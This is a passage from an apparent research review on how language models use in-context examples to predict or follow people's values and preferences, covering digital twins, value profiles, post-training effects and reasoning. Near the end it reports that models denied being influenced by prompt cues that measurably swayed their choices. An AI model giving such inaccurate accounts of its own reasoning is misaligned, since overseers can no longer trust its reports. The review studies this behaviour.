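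A separate set of 120 people rated the final responses to new questions. The table shows how much higher or lower their groups rated GPT-4o's responses, on a five-point scale, than its responses to prompts without examples.

| Group | Examples chosen by similarity | Examples chosen by SPICA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Religious Democrats | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Non-religious Democrats | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Religious Republicans | −0.07 | +0.09 |
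| Non-religious Republicans | −0.11 | +0.05 |

Republicans gave lower ratings when the prompt contained similar examples with their own group's preferences than when it contained no examples. SPICA reversed that, raising both Republican groups' ratings by 0.16, but it lowered the average for non-religious Democrats by 0.08. These effects are small, and no method was significantly better than the others when the four groups were pooled. The gain for non-religious Republicans was just significant (p = 0.044), but the researchers tested several groups and had only about 20 raters in each. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the examples made almost no difference overall.

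The content of each example also seemed to matter. In an earlier round with GPT-4o, prompts that showed a group's favourite and least favourite responses raised ratings by 0.10, whereas prompts with only the favourite lowered them by 0.04. A favourite response alone doesn't specify what the group liked about it.

### The groups served worst

Liu and colleagues found that models' ordinary answers were furthest from public opinion in Bangladesh, Myanmar, Libya and Egypt. DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.7 for the United States and 78.6 for Egypt. The prompts didn't mention a country, so these scores measure whose opinions the model expresses by default, not how much it knows about Egypt. Any model that gave roughly the world's average answer would also score low for countries with unusual opinions.

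None of those four countries was among the ten in the test of names and examples, so the study can't show whether examples would close the gap. Vietnam scored lowest of the ten and remained lowest with a name, examples and its own language, despite gaining almost six points.

Choenni and Shutova covered a wider range of countries, though with older models. When prompted in Urdu, BLOOMz, a multilingual model, improved on 49% of the statements it had got wrong about Pakistan but did worse on 36%. For Indonesia, the figures were 51% and 39%. Llama did much better on the United States, improving on 73% and doing worse on 18%. Part of the difference comes from the models, since BLOOMz improved on only 51% of the statements about the United States.

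Poor results for a group can therefore have at least two causes. A model may know little about the group, in which case better examples would have to teach it something. Or it may know enough but start from a default that suits other people, as GPT-4o perhaps did with Republicans, and then well-chosen examples could correct it. (Post-training may also make some models less responsive to examples.)

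### When a group disagrees with itself

When a group's members disagree, the group arguably has no single preference for examples to specify. Labeling each example with the majority's answer leaves out the members who disagree. As with majority votes among annotators, it can also produce a set of answers that no member would give.

The objection holds for majority labels. Choenni and Shutova acknowledge that their method aims for complete agreement with the majority, and suggest that a model could be less certain where people are divided. SPICA's results also support the objection. When its researchers merged the four groups into one, measuring agreement and strength of feeling added little beyond similarity, and they expect the method to help less in any group with weak shared norms.

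Using the full distribution of a group's answers avoids part of the problem, because the model then has to predict how the group is divided. But each distribution covers only one question. Suppose half a country wants higher taxes and half wants more spending on the army. The same people might want both, or the two halves might not overlap at all. The separate distributions would be identical in either case, so they can't show whether the country has one bloc that favours both policies or two camps that each favour only one.

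Individual members' answers contain this missing information. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, used such answers to study political bias in models. They gave each model 60 yes-or-no answers from one Swiss member of parliament and asked it to predict that person's answer to another question. After repeating this for 192 members, they compared the average predicted share of "yes" with the real share.

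The members were almost evenly split on wealth redistribution, criminal justice and environmental protection, with majorities of only 51% to 52%. The largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, still predicted individual members' answers to these questions with 93% to 94% accuracy. Over all seven questions it scored 88.8%, compared with 61.6% for always giving the more common answer. Its predicted share of "yes" answers for the whole parliament was, on average, within five percentage points of the real share. A divided group can therefore be highly predictable from its members' answers, even though no single set of labels could describe it.

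Smaller models did much worse. The eight-billion-parameter Llama scored 64.1%, barely above the baseline. On whether a parent should stay at home with children, it and the 70-billion-parameter version both scored 70.1%, exactly what they would get by giving every member the same answer. Even the largest model got only 67% on whether innocent people have anything to fear from state security measures, so the 60 answers did not fully specify every opinion.

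A control with random "yes" and "no" answers shows how much of the examples' effect came from their format. Haller and colleagues reworded each question 50 times and measured how many percentage points a model's apparent bias varied by.

| Llama 3.1 model | No examples | Random answers | Real answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B Instruct | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| 70B Instruct | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
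| 405B Instruct | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |

For the smallest model, random answers made the results about as stable as real answers did, much as random labels preserved accuracy in the experiments by Min and colleagues. For the largest model, real answers made the results clearly more stable than random ones did. Real answers also changed the size of the measured biases and, in a few cases, their direction.

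Members of parliament are an unusually easy case, because they belong to parties and tend to hold positions that go together. A model that classified a member as a typical Swiss conservative or social democrat could predict many answers without learning anything specific to that person. Ordinary voters are less consistent, and few have answered 60 political questions. For a group of ordinary people, the method would also need answers from a representative sample of members, far more than the five majority labels or distributions used in the other experiments.

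## How much of an individual's examples the model uses

Ordinary people's opinions are harder to predict than politicians', so a model has to learn more from their examples. But it can still improve its predictions a great deal by learning only whether a person tends to give high or low ratings.

With the invented raters in Gupta's earlier example, learning only each person's average halved the error without showing which items anyone preferred.

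### Shuffling a person's own ratings

Gupta looked for the same effect in real ratings of coats and films, with 200 people in each test. Gupta gave a model 24 of a person's past ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, and had it predict that person's ratings of up to 16 other items. The model received the features of each coat or the genres of each film, but not the film's title. In the control condition, Gupta shuffled the 24 ratings among the same items.

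Gupta compared the two language models, Qwen3 (4 billion parameters) and Phi-4 (14 billion), with ridge regression, a simple statistical method that gives each feature a weight. Ridge regression fits the weights to the person's 24 ratings but penalizes large weights. The table shows the average error in points.

| Prediction | Coats | Films |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, no history | 1.694 | 1.029 |
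| Qwen, shuffled ratings | 1.218 | 0.957 |
| Qwen, true ratings | 1.074 | 0.937 |
| Phi, no history | 1.236 | 0.986 |
| Phi, shuffled ratings | 1.115 | 0.950 |
| Phi, true ratings | 0.910 | 0.921 |
| Ridge regression, shuffled ratings | 1.129 | 0.865 |
| Ridge regression, true ratings | 0.914 | 0.845 |
| Always answering 3 | 1.236 | 0.984 |
| Always giving the person's median rating | 0.923 | 0.817 |

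On coats, shuffling left about 77% of Qwen's improvement over having no history, but only 37% of Phi's. Qwen therefore seems to have learned mostly how people rate, while Phi relied more on which coats each person had liked.

Much of Qwen's improvement came from correcting its tendency to rate too high, which requires little information about the individual. Without any history, it overestimated the ratings by 1.4 points on average and did far worse than answering 3 every time. With shuffled ratings, it did only slightly better than answering 3. Shuffled ratings can mislead a model that looks for a pattern in them, so the 37% for Phi probably understates how much a person's general rating level helped.

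With true ratings, Phi's error was hardly lower than the error from always giving the person's median. But its predictions carried some information about which coats the person rated higher, which the median can't convey. When a person had rated two coats differently, Phi put them in the right order 60% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% with shuffled ratings. The figure was 55% for Qwen and 64% for ridge regression.

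On films, shuffling raised the error by 0.020 points for Qwen and 0.029 for Phi, and neither increase was statistically significant after Gupta corrected for the number of comparisons. Shuffling raised the error of ridge regression by a similar amount, so the film genres probably contained little information that any method could use. Ridge regression beat Qwen in both tests and Phi on films, and it roughly tied with Phi on coats.

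The effect of correct pairing on coats is convincing, but it may not reflect individual taste. If most people like the same kinds of coat, anyone's ratings will partly reflect that. Shuffling also left about eight of the 24 ratings unchanged on average. This is one researcher's study of two small models, limited to tastes in coats and films. Moral judgements might follow more orderly patterns, or depend on distinctions that a list of features would miss.

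### Hundreds of earlier answers

Twenty-four ratings may be too few. For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia, Gui and colleagues asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic choices. They gave a model most of each person's answers and had it predict the rest, which came mainly from classic experiments on judgement. The same people answered these test questions again at least two weeks after their first answers.

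The model's accuracy was 71.7%, with partial credit for numerical answers that were close. People matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy, so the model reached 88% of the human score. That percentage makes the model look better than it is, because random guessing would have reached 72% of the human score. The model covered a little over half the distance between random guessing and people's own consistency.

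Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then ran 19 new studies with people from the same sample, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They compared a model given all of a person's earlier answers with one given only 14 demographic facts, including party and religion, and one given no information about the person. The last column below shows how closely the predictions tracked differences between people on the same question, with 1 being perfect.

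| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers, including those facts | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The hundreds of extra answers made almost no difference to accuracy, but they did help the model tell people apart. Peng and colleagues show how this can happen with two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that predicts 3 for both is off by one point each time. Predicting 3 and 5 gives the same error but correctly ranks the second person as feeling less in control. With Gupta's invented raters, the error shrank but the ranking did not improve.

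A correlation of 0.197 is still low, and corresponds to about 4% of the variation between people. The predictions were also closer to the model's answers without any information about the person than to the person's actual answers. The examples had moved the predictions roughly toward the person's answers, but not very far.

### General level and particular opinions

People give different answers on different days, so some of what the model missed may have been unpredictable. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, used the repeated answers in the Twin-2K-500 data to estimate how much. They split each answer into parts:

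answer = average answer to the question + person's general level + person's particular opinion + noise.

The general level is how far above or below average a person's answers usually are. The particular opinion is the stable part of their answers that remains after subtracting that level. For example, someone might like jazz more than most people do and cilantro less.

Once the average answer to each question is subtracted, 6.4% of the remaining variation in these real answers came from people's general levels, 54.8% from their particular opinions and 38.8% from noise. Particular opinions therefore mattered about 8.5 times as much as general level. In Gupta's invented ratings, general level mattered four times as much as taste when measured by squared error, because a person's level moved a rating by one point and their taste moved it by half a point.

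The model recovered about a third of the variation in people's general levels, which matter less, but only about a tenth of the variation in their particular opinions. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the variation in particular opinions, so most of what the model missed there was not noise.

A high accuracy score doesn't show that a model uses an individual's examples, because a method can score well without using anything about the individual. Ahn and colleagues found that predicting the average answer to a question for everyone beat the language model's predictions in all four datasets they examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. This isn't a practical alternative to the model, because it requires other people's answers to the same question.

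The model recovered about a quarter of the variation in particular opinions on ten political questions about whether people supported specific policies, but less than 1% on 29 questions from other tasks. People's opinions were about equally stable in both sets, so the difference wasn't due to noise.

The model may do this by recognising a known viewpoint. Each person's record included their party and ideology, and a model has learned a lot about what liberals and conservatives think of policies. It has probably learned much less about how people's personality test answers relate to their judgement of a gamble. However, Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political questions than on others in their new studies, so the advantage may be limited to questions where opinion follows party lines.

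### Whether the model uses this person's answers

Researchers can test whether a model uses a person's history by replacing it with someone else's. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) points out that the two histories usually differ in subject as well as in preferences. If a gardener's history helps a model answer the gardener's questions more than a cyclist's history does, the reason could be the information about plants rather than the gardener's preferences.

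Surveys mostly avoid this problem because everyone answers the same questions. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned each set of predictions to a different participant in the same study, the share of variation between people that the predictions explained fell from 4.4% to almost nothing. The model had therefore learned a little that was specific to each person, or at least to people like them.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a long-running survey of Dutch households. One test used people's earlier answers to predict their 2023 answers on subjects such as politics, religion, work and health. With no information about the person, GPT-5.4 predicted the exact answer 47.8% of the time. Providing 34 background facts raised this to 50.7%, and adding a written summary of the person's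 past answers raised it to 52.1%. Including the past answers most similar to each question brought it to 53.1%.

All the earlier answers together added 2.4 points beyond the background facts. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained about the same amount. The models did best when most people gave the same answer and worst for people with unusual answers, whose examples should matter most.

The models also failed to reproduce the groups of like-minded people that Jia and colleagues found in the real answers. For most combinations of model and prompt, the predicted groups matched the real ones no better than chance. A model can thus predict the overall split of opinion on each question quite well and still get wrong which opinions the same people tend to hold.

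World Values Survey answers would allow a more direct test of moral and religious views. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024) has already turned about 93,000 respondents' answers into statements that a model can read. Replacing a respondent's example answers with those of someone else from the same country would keep the country's typical views and remove the individual's. This would be a better control than shuffling each respondent's answers among the questions, because the questions have different answer options.

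### Information that the model leaves unused

The low scores could mean that a person's past answers contain little relevant information, or that the model fails to use the information they contain. Ahn and colleagues compared the language model with a ridge regression that used the same personal records. In the Twin-2K-500 data, the regression explained 15.4% of the variation between people, while the language model explained 5.3%. On the newer studies by Peng and colleagues, the regression explained 9.0% and the language model 4.4%.

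The regression had an important advantage because it was trained on other participants' answers to each test question. It could use the fact that anxious people tend to reject a certain gamble, for example, whereas the language model had to rely on prior knowledge or a guess. Still, the result shows that the records contained considerably more information than the model used.

*The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas* (Li, Peris and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found the same gap with much weaker models, using answers from Pew's surveys of Americans. When the prompt included five of a person's answers to related questions, models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters correctly predicted 30% to 39% of that person's other answers. That was at most a few percentage points better than with no personal information, except for GPT-J, which gained 13 points.

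Li and colleagues then represented each person as a list of 16 numbers, arranged so that people with similar answers had similar lists. They trained a small network to turn these numbers into an input for the language model. With five answers from each new person, this method was right 47% to 49% of the time, and with 100 answers it was right 53% to 59%. Some of its advantage came from learning the common answers to the survey questions in training, but the gain from more answers must have come mostly from information about the individual.

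*APeB* (2026) reports a similar gap in choosing items for users. The language models did better with a user's own history than with a shuffled or deliberately altered one, so they made some use of it. But they gained little from it overall, while UniSAR, a recommendation program trained for this kind of task, gained a lot. Having the model first write down the user's preferences helped GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 slightly and made no difference to GPT-5.2.

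### Descriptions in place of examples

A written description of what the examples reveal about a person might still help if another model has learned to use such descriptions. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tested this with short profiles of a person's values, such as "High tolerance for offensive language". One model wrote the profile from some of the person's ratings, and another, the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, used it to predict the person's other ratings.

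To measure how useful a profile is, the researchers trained one version of Gemma with it and another without it, using half the raters, and tested both on the other half. The measure is

usable information = average loss without the profile − average loss with it,

where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's real rating. If the profile raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.6, the loss falls from 1 bit to 0.74, so the profile provided 0.26 bits. The researchers measured the information in demonstrations and in demographic facts in the same way.

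They used six datasets and gave the most weight to the four largest, which cover US political opinions, hate speech, toxicity in chatbot conversations and moral judgements. Demonstrations generally carried the most information, followed by profiles and then demographics. The exception was US political opinions, where demographics included party and ideology and predicted more than profiles did. On all four large datasets, the best profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information in the demonstrations.

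This is good evidence that a few sentences can capture most of what a trained model gets from a person's examples. In a separate test, Google's Gemini correctly matched two profiles to the predictions made from them 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, so the predictions must have followed the ordinary meaning of the profiles.

Sorensen and colleagues also replaced the individual profiles with a few shared ones. For toxicity, just two shared profiles kept 60% of the usable information, and they differed mainly in how sensitive the raters were to offensive language overall. Much of what the examples had conveyed was therefore how strict each person was, so keeping 70% of the information doesn't necessarily mean keeping a detailed picture of someone's values.

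Strictness about offensive language can itself be a value, unlike a habit of giving coats low ratings, because someone who finds more comments harmful may well care more about avoiding harm. Shuffling that person's ratings would preserve their strictness, so a test based on shuffling would count it as a mere tendency. To learn whether examples convey more than strictness, a study would have to test whether they also convey which kinds of comment the person objects to. The value-profile study didn't include such a test.

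On US political opinions, two shared profiles kept 51% of the usable information, and eight did about as well as a separate profile for each person. One group that shared a profile was mostly liberal and another was almost entirely conservative, although the profiles were made without demographic data. For these questions, the examples seem mainly to have indicated which of a few familiar outlooks a person held.

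The moral judgements were harder to group, but each "rater" in that dataset was a single value, right or duty, such as individual liberty, rather than a person, with various actions judged from that point of view. The result is therefore evidence that examples can convey one clearly defined value, whereas real people have to weigh such values against each other.

Descriptions also did worse than ratings in Gupta's coat experiment, where a program called Mem0 had Qwen write notes about each person from their ratings. Phi's error was 1.059 with the notes and 0.910 with the ratings, so replacing the ratings with notes lost nearly half of the improvement they gave over having no history. Unlike Gemma, Phi had no special training in using the notes. The notes may also have left out details that matter for predicting an exact score.

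### Preferences that stereotypes cannot predict

A model that seems to learn someone's preferences might be relying on a stereotype, such as that enthusiastic people like enthusiastic replies. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, removed this shortcut by using a hidden random rule to link simulated users' traits to their preferences. The traits, such as enthusiasm, showed in how the users wrote, and the preferences were about the style of a chatbot's responses, such as whether they were persuasive. Enthusiastic users might like persuasive responses in one run and dislike them in the next.

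The rule was the same for everyone within a run, so a program could learn it from the reactions of up to 4,000 training users. It had to apply the rule to new users after seeing only two of their earlier prompts. A model that ignored the user would be expected to win half the comparisons with an ordinary response, whatever style the judging model favoured.

The researchers had good reason to guard against the judge's preferences. A model's personalisation score more than doubled when they told it to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about the user.

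The table shows roughly how often each method beat an ordinary response, in per cent and leaving out ties.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples from similar training users | 50 | 54 |
| Summaries of similar users' preferences | 49 | 54 |
| Preference predicted by a trained classifier | 58 | 64 |
| User's true main preference | 62 | 74 |

The examples in the first row were the responses that three similar users had liked most and least. They made no difference to Llama and helped Qwen only a little, while a small classifier trained on many users did much better. With four earlier prompts from each new user, the classifier's figure for Qwen rose to 69%, but the examples helped no more than before.

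These results suggest that models have trouble learning an arbitrary preference from a few examples in the prompt. But the program that chose the examples often matched users by topic when it should have matched them by style, so some of the examples probably came from users with different preferences. Using a person's own reactions as examples might have worked better. The test is also harder than ordinary life, where a person's traits usually have some connection to their preferences that a model can reasonably use.

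### Finding the examples that apply

People can also want different things in different situations, so a model has to work out which of their examples are relevant. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 756 simulated histories, each containing eight earlier conversations and a new request. In one, a researcher wants to emphasise classical methods when writing with Dr. Chen, but computational ones when writing with Dr. Park. The user reveals preferences only through feedback on the chatbot's drafts.

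The task was to infer what the user would want from the new response. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the ten models tested, but only 49% of the expectations it inferred were right, and it found 65% of the user's real ones. Its combined score on these two measures rose from 56% to 76% when Kim and colleagues removed the irrelevant conversations. Most other models gained 20 to 30 points, so a large part of their difficulty came from finding the relevant evidence.

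The researchers also read 50 of the worst answers from each of two models. DeepSeek-R1 relied on a preference from the wrong situation in 86% of them. Llama 3.1 405B made that mistake in 40%, and in half it guessed from the new request alone. Summarising each conversation first raised the weakest model's score by 13 points but barely helped the strongest ones.

Most models could act on a preference once they knew it. When Kim and colleagues stated the preference directly, GPT-4o scored seven of the ten models above 9 out of 10 for satisfying it. The best score was 7.7 when the models had only the conversations. By contrast, Samanta and colleagues found that models working with film ratings could identify a user's type but didn't reliably use it. The results may differ because a stated preference works as an instruction, while a model that knows a user's type still has to calculate a rating.

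The histories in CUPID are synthetic, and the preferences in them concern how to carry out tasks more than what is right or wrong. But moral opinions depend on circumstances too. A person might condemn lying to a customer but approve of lying to protect a relative. If a prompt contains ten of their judgements about business and one about family, a model could easily apply the business standard to a new question about family. The models tested in CUPID also relied more on recent conversations than earlier ones, so the answer could depend on whether the family example came first or last.

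## How post-training and reasoning change the response to examples

Most of the models that made little use of people's examples in these tests were post-trained, so the difficulty could come from post-training rather than from a general limit on what a model can learn from a prompt. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen and colleagues tested this by giving the same examples to base models and their post-trained versions. They used both subjective tasks and tasks with right answers, so the results for the two kinds of task can be compared directly.

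### Drawing out a skill and following a person

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish drawing out a capability from in-context steerability by how certain the model can be of the answer. Once examples have shown that the task is translation, the model can already predict the correct answer with confidence. To predict one person's survey answers, it has to allow for many people who could have given the examples and narrow them down as it sees more. Predicting the next number from an unknown random process takes the same ability.

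To measure it, the researchers compiled Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Many of the tasks involve predicting an individual's opinions, ratings or preferences between chatbot responses. Others involve poems in a particular form, random numbers or reasoning under uncertainty, so a low score doesn't always mean that a model failed to follow someone's values.

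Each prompt described the task and then gave examples, and the model predicted each answer from the earlier examples. The researchers compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried three prompt layouts with each post-trained model and kept the best result, so an unfamiliar layout probably doesn't explain the outcome. The table shows how often post-training changed accuracy significantly, with one comparison for each task and model family.

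| Tasks | Comparisons | Lower accuracy | No significant change | Higher accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spectrum Suite | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| General capabilities | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

(The paper's counts leave one comparison in each row unaccounted for.)

Post-training lowered accuracy in almost half of the comparisons on varied judgements and other distributions, but in only a twelfth of the comparisons on general capabilities. Two of the seven gains on Spectrum Suite were in predicting which chatbot response a person would prefer, which is close to what post-training optimises.

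### Wrong answers and overconfident ones

A statistically significant fall in accuracy can be small. One of the tasks gives a model up to 21 of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and asks it to predict the next one. The table shows accuracy in per cent and the average loss, which is again the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's real answer.

| Model | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: post-trained | Loss: base | Loss: post-trained |
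| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1 | 40.4 | 1.50 | 4.10 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1 | 40.6 | 1.74 | 4.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6 | 39.4 | 1.57 | 1.76 |

Accuracy fell by about two points at most, while the loss rose steeply for Gemma and Qwen. With natural logarithms, a loss of 1.50 corresponds to a typical probability of 22% for the real answer, and a loss of 4.10 to less than 2%. Post-trained Gemma picked the right answer almost as often as the base model, but when it was wrong, it gave the person's actual answer almost no probability. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the base model.

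An application that needs only a best guess at someone's answer would lose little by using the post-trained model, but one that needs to know how uncertain the guess is, or how a group would divide, could lose a great deal. The model may still have better information than its probabilities reflect, since GPT-4 predicted groups' opinions much more accurately when Meister and colleagues had it write down percentages.

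These scores also don't isolate the response to examples, because they average a model's performance after one example, two examples and so on without subtracting its performance with none. In a separate test without examples, the post-trained models matched the real distribution of answers less closely than the base models on all seven datasets. Part of the gap in scores must therefore come from the post-trained models' worse starting point.

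Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may create priors too strong for examples to override, or may train models too heavily on tasks with a single right answer, but they don't choose between these explanations. Size may also matter, because the models in their study had at most 14 billion parameters. The 405-billion-parameter Llama that predicted Swiss politicians' answers well from 60 other answers was post-trained, so post-training evidently doesn't stop a large model from using examples.

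### Training models to use examples

Sorensen and colleagues' remedy, also called Spectrum Tuning, is a different kind of post-training. It starts from a base model and works as follows:

1. Choose a task, such as predicting one person's survey answers, and put its examples in random order.
2. Write a description of the task, then each question and answer in turn, with an end marker after every answer. Leave out the description a fifth of the time.
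3. Have the model predict each answer from everything before it, and adjust its weights to make the real answer more probable. Don't train it to predict the description or the questions. If there is no description, don't count the first answer either, because nothing yet shows what the task is.
4. Repeat with other tasks, going through about 38,800 such sequences once.

The model must predict the first answer from the description alone, so its best strategy is to spread its probability over the possible answers in proportion to how common they are. It predicts later answers better if it also learns from the earlier ones. A single pass through the data makes it harder for the model to succeed by memorising answers.

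The researchers tested the trained models on datasets from sources not used in training. On multiple-choice tasks, the loss was lower than the base model's in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy was about the same in ten, better in three and worse in two. The method therefore mostly made the models' probabilities more realistic, and changed their best guess less often. On the World Values Survey task, accuracy was 42.6% for Gemma, 44.3% for Qwen and 41.7% for Llama.

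Much of the models' improvement seems to have come from practice at predicting answers from other answers, rather than from practice on human disagreement. When the researchers trained models on only 3,900 sequences, those from ordinary capability tasks worked almost as well as those from Spectrum Suite. In both cases, the loss on multiple-choice tasks with examples was 3% higher than with full Spectrum Tuning. Data with varied answers mattered more when the model had to predict a distribution without examples.

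The ability also seems to remain in some form after ordinary post-training. When the researchers started from a post-trained model instead of a base model, Spectrum Tuning reduced its average loss from 2.6 times that of the standard version to 1.08 times.

*Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier attempt to make models rely on examples. The researchers began with Flan-PaLM, a set of Google models trained to follow instructions. Such a model can often ignore the examples, because the instruction and labels such as "positive" already define the task. The researchers therefore removed the instructions from 22 datasets, replaced the labels with arbitrary words, numbers and strings of letters, and trained the models to predict these labels from examples.

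They tested the models on 11 other tasks, including detecting hate speech and the stance of tweets, with four examples per label. Random guessing would have scored 42.4% on average.

| Model | Arbitrary labels, no instruction: before | After | Ordinary labels and instruction: before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion parameters | 44.2 | 52.8 | 63.9 | 57.6 |
| 62 billion | 50.5 | 60.3 | 74.3 | 75.5 |
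| 540 billion | 58.1 | 63.6 | 82.2 | 84.4 |

All three models got better at learning from examples alone. But the smallest did worse on ordinary prompts, and Wei and colleagues suggest that the training had overridden some of its useful knowledge.

Symbol tuning also made the models more responsive to flipped labels, although the training included none. Instruction training had reduced accuracy measured against the flipped labels to well below chance, because the models kept giving the ordinary answers. Symbol tuning raised it by 27 to 34 points, to at least the level of the base models. The average was still no better than chance, so the models relied less on their priors but could not follow the reversed rule reliably.

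### Training towards one side of a value

Developers usually pursue many aims in post-training, so comparing released models can't show which aim makes a model harder to steer. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, isolated one possible cause by training models to favour a single side of a value. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions covering six cultural dimensions, such as collectivism versus individualism. Each decision has two answers, one for each side. For instance, a question about tolerance for uncertainty asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

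The researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each side of each dimension, which made 12 copies of each model. They kept back all the questions about work and family, along with a third of the others, for testing. The tests used three kinds of prompt:

- A default prompt asked the question without mentioning a viewpoint.
- A steering prompt described one side as a principle and told the model to follow it.
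- A recognition prompt gave the same description but asked which answer expressed it.

A question counted as steerable or recognised only if the model answered correctly for both sides. A model that always gave the answer favoured in training would therefore score zero.

The change in the default answers follows from the way this kind of training works. When a reward-trained model has two possible answers, its ideal odds are

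odds after training = odds before training × exp(β × reward gap),

where a larger β lets the model move further from its starting point. Suppose the two answers begin with equal odds and one earns 0.1 more reward. With β = 10 the model would choose it 73% of the time, and with β = 50 more than 99% of the time. A slight preference in the training data can thus become a near-certain answer.

Dierking and colleagues found that models that could at first follow either side became steadily harder to steer towards the one that training opposed. The formula does not require a model to ignore an explicit request for the other side, because such a request is a different prompt. The effect appeared with three common training methods, extended to the questions about work and family, and grew when the researchers raised β. A smaller experiment applied the same approach to Pew survey questions on which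 the majorities of two demographic groups disagreed.

A model that fails to follow a requested view may refuse to adopt it or may not recognise which answer fits it. In most of the failures, the model also failed the recognition prompt. Less often, it recognised the right answer but didn't give it. The researchers then took the fully trained Llama models, whose steering and recognition scores were both near zero, and trained them only on recognition questions. After a few updates, both scores were above 90%, while the default answers mostly stayed the same.

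These results link steering to recognition, but a model that fails the recognition prompt may still understand the difference. The prompt offered the same pair of answers as a training question would, so a model that strongly favored individualist answers might choose one whatever the question was. This explanation fits the quick recovery, and it fits the finding that some partly trained models could still argue for the opposing side in their own words after they had stopped choosing its answers. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the steering and recognition prompts had similar wording, so training on one may have carried over to the other.

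The experiment steered the models with written descriptions rather than examples. If a model can't connect "prioritise the group" with the collectivist answer, it will probably struggle to infer collectivism from someone's choices. But examples show which answers fit a view, so they might help the model make that connection. Repeating the experiment with ten collectivist answers in place of the description would show which effect is stronger.

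Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep the default from collapsing. A developer would choose a target distribution of views, and training would pull the model towards it while still rewarding good answers. In theory, the resulting share of each view is proportional to

(share under ordinary training)^(1−α) × (target share)^α,

where α sets the strength of the pull. If ordinary training produced a 99–1 split and the target were 50–50, then α = 0.5 would give 91–9. Two preliminary tests moved the default in the intended direction, but the researchers have not yet tested whether the method preserves steerability.

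### Three examples and a chance to reason

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This could weaken the effect of examples by leading a model back to its usual view, or it could help the model work out what the examples have in common.

Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested this with a moral triage task in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. The model had to choose which of two groups to save from death. Each group had one to ten people, and the groups differed in gender, age, wealth, handedness or nationality. The five models were DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B. The researchers could turn on a reasoning mode in every model except Llama, which they told to think step by step.

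The researchers asked each question first without added context, then with a cue that favoured one group, and then with a matching cue that favoured the other. Six of the seven kinds of cue were a single sentence, such as a statement of the user's preference. The seventh was a set of three earlier exchanges in which the assistant chose the favoured group even though it was smaller.

They also used BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. In one of its questions, a grandson and a grandmother are trying to book a cab, and the model has to answer who was uncomfortable using the phone. The story doesn't contain the answer, and the researchers removed the "unknown" option to force a choice. In the three examples for this task, the answer was always the same kind of person, such as the older one.

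The effect of a cue was the change it produced in log-odds:

effect = log-odds of choosing the favoured group with the cue − log-odds without it.

The table shows how reasoning changed the size of this effect.

| Cue | Moral triage | BBQ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three examples | +223% | +251% |
| User preference, emotional appeal or role-play | −65% on average | −5% to −26% |

An increase of 223% makes the effect about 3.2 times as strong, so examples that had moved a model from 50% to 67% would instead move it from 50% to 91%. In the triage task, models given no added context chose to save the larger group 97% of the time with reasoning and 82% without it. But three examples could lead reasoning models to save the smaller group.

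The written reasoning suggests why. Models often discounted a user's wishes on principle, but treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule. When the examples favoured right-handed people, Grok noticed the pattern and then looked for a reason right-handedness might be more valuable. DeepSeek inferred from other examples that the task put rich people first.

Models' accounts of their own choices are not always reliable. Blandfort and colleagues asked models afterwards whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them. When a cue had significantly pushed choices in the wrong direction, the models identified the cue but denied that it had affected them 78% of the time. Some cues also had strong effects when the reasoning didn't mention them. The reasoning traces make the hidden-rule explanation plausible, but the evidence that reasoning strengthened the examples' effect comes from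 the choices themselves.

### What the matching examples reveal

Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 chose to save the rich group 15% of the time. Examples that favoured the rich raised this to 48%, but examples that favoured the poor also raised it, to 40%. Testing both kinds of examples showed that most of the increase did not depend on which group the examples favoured.

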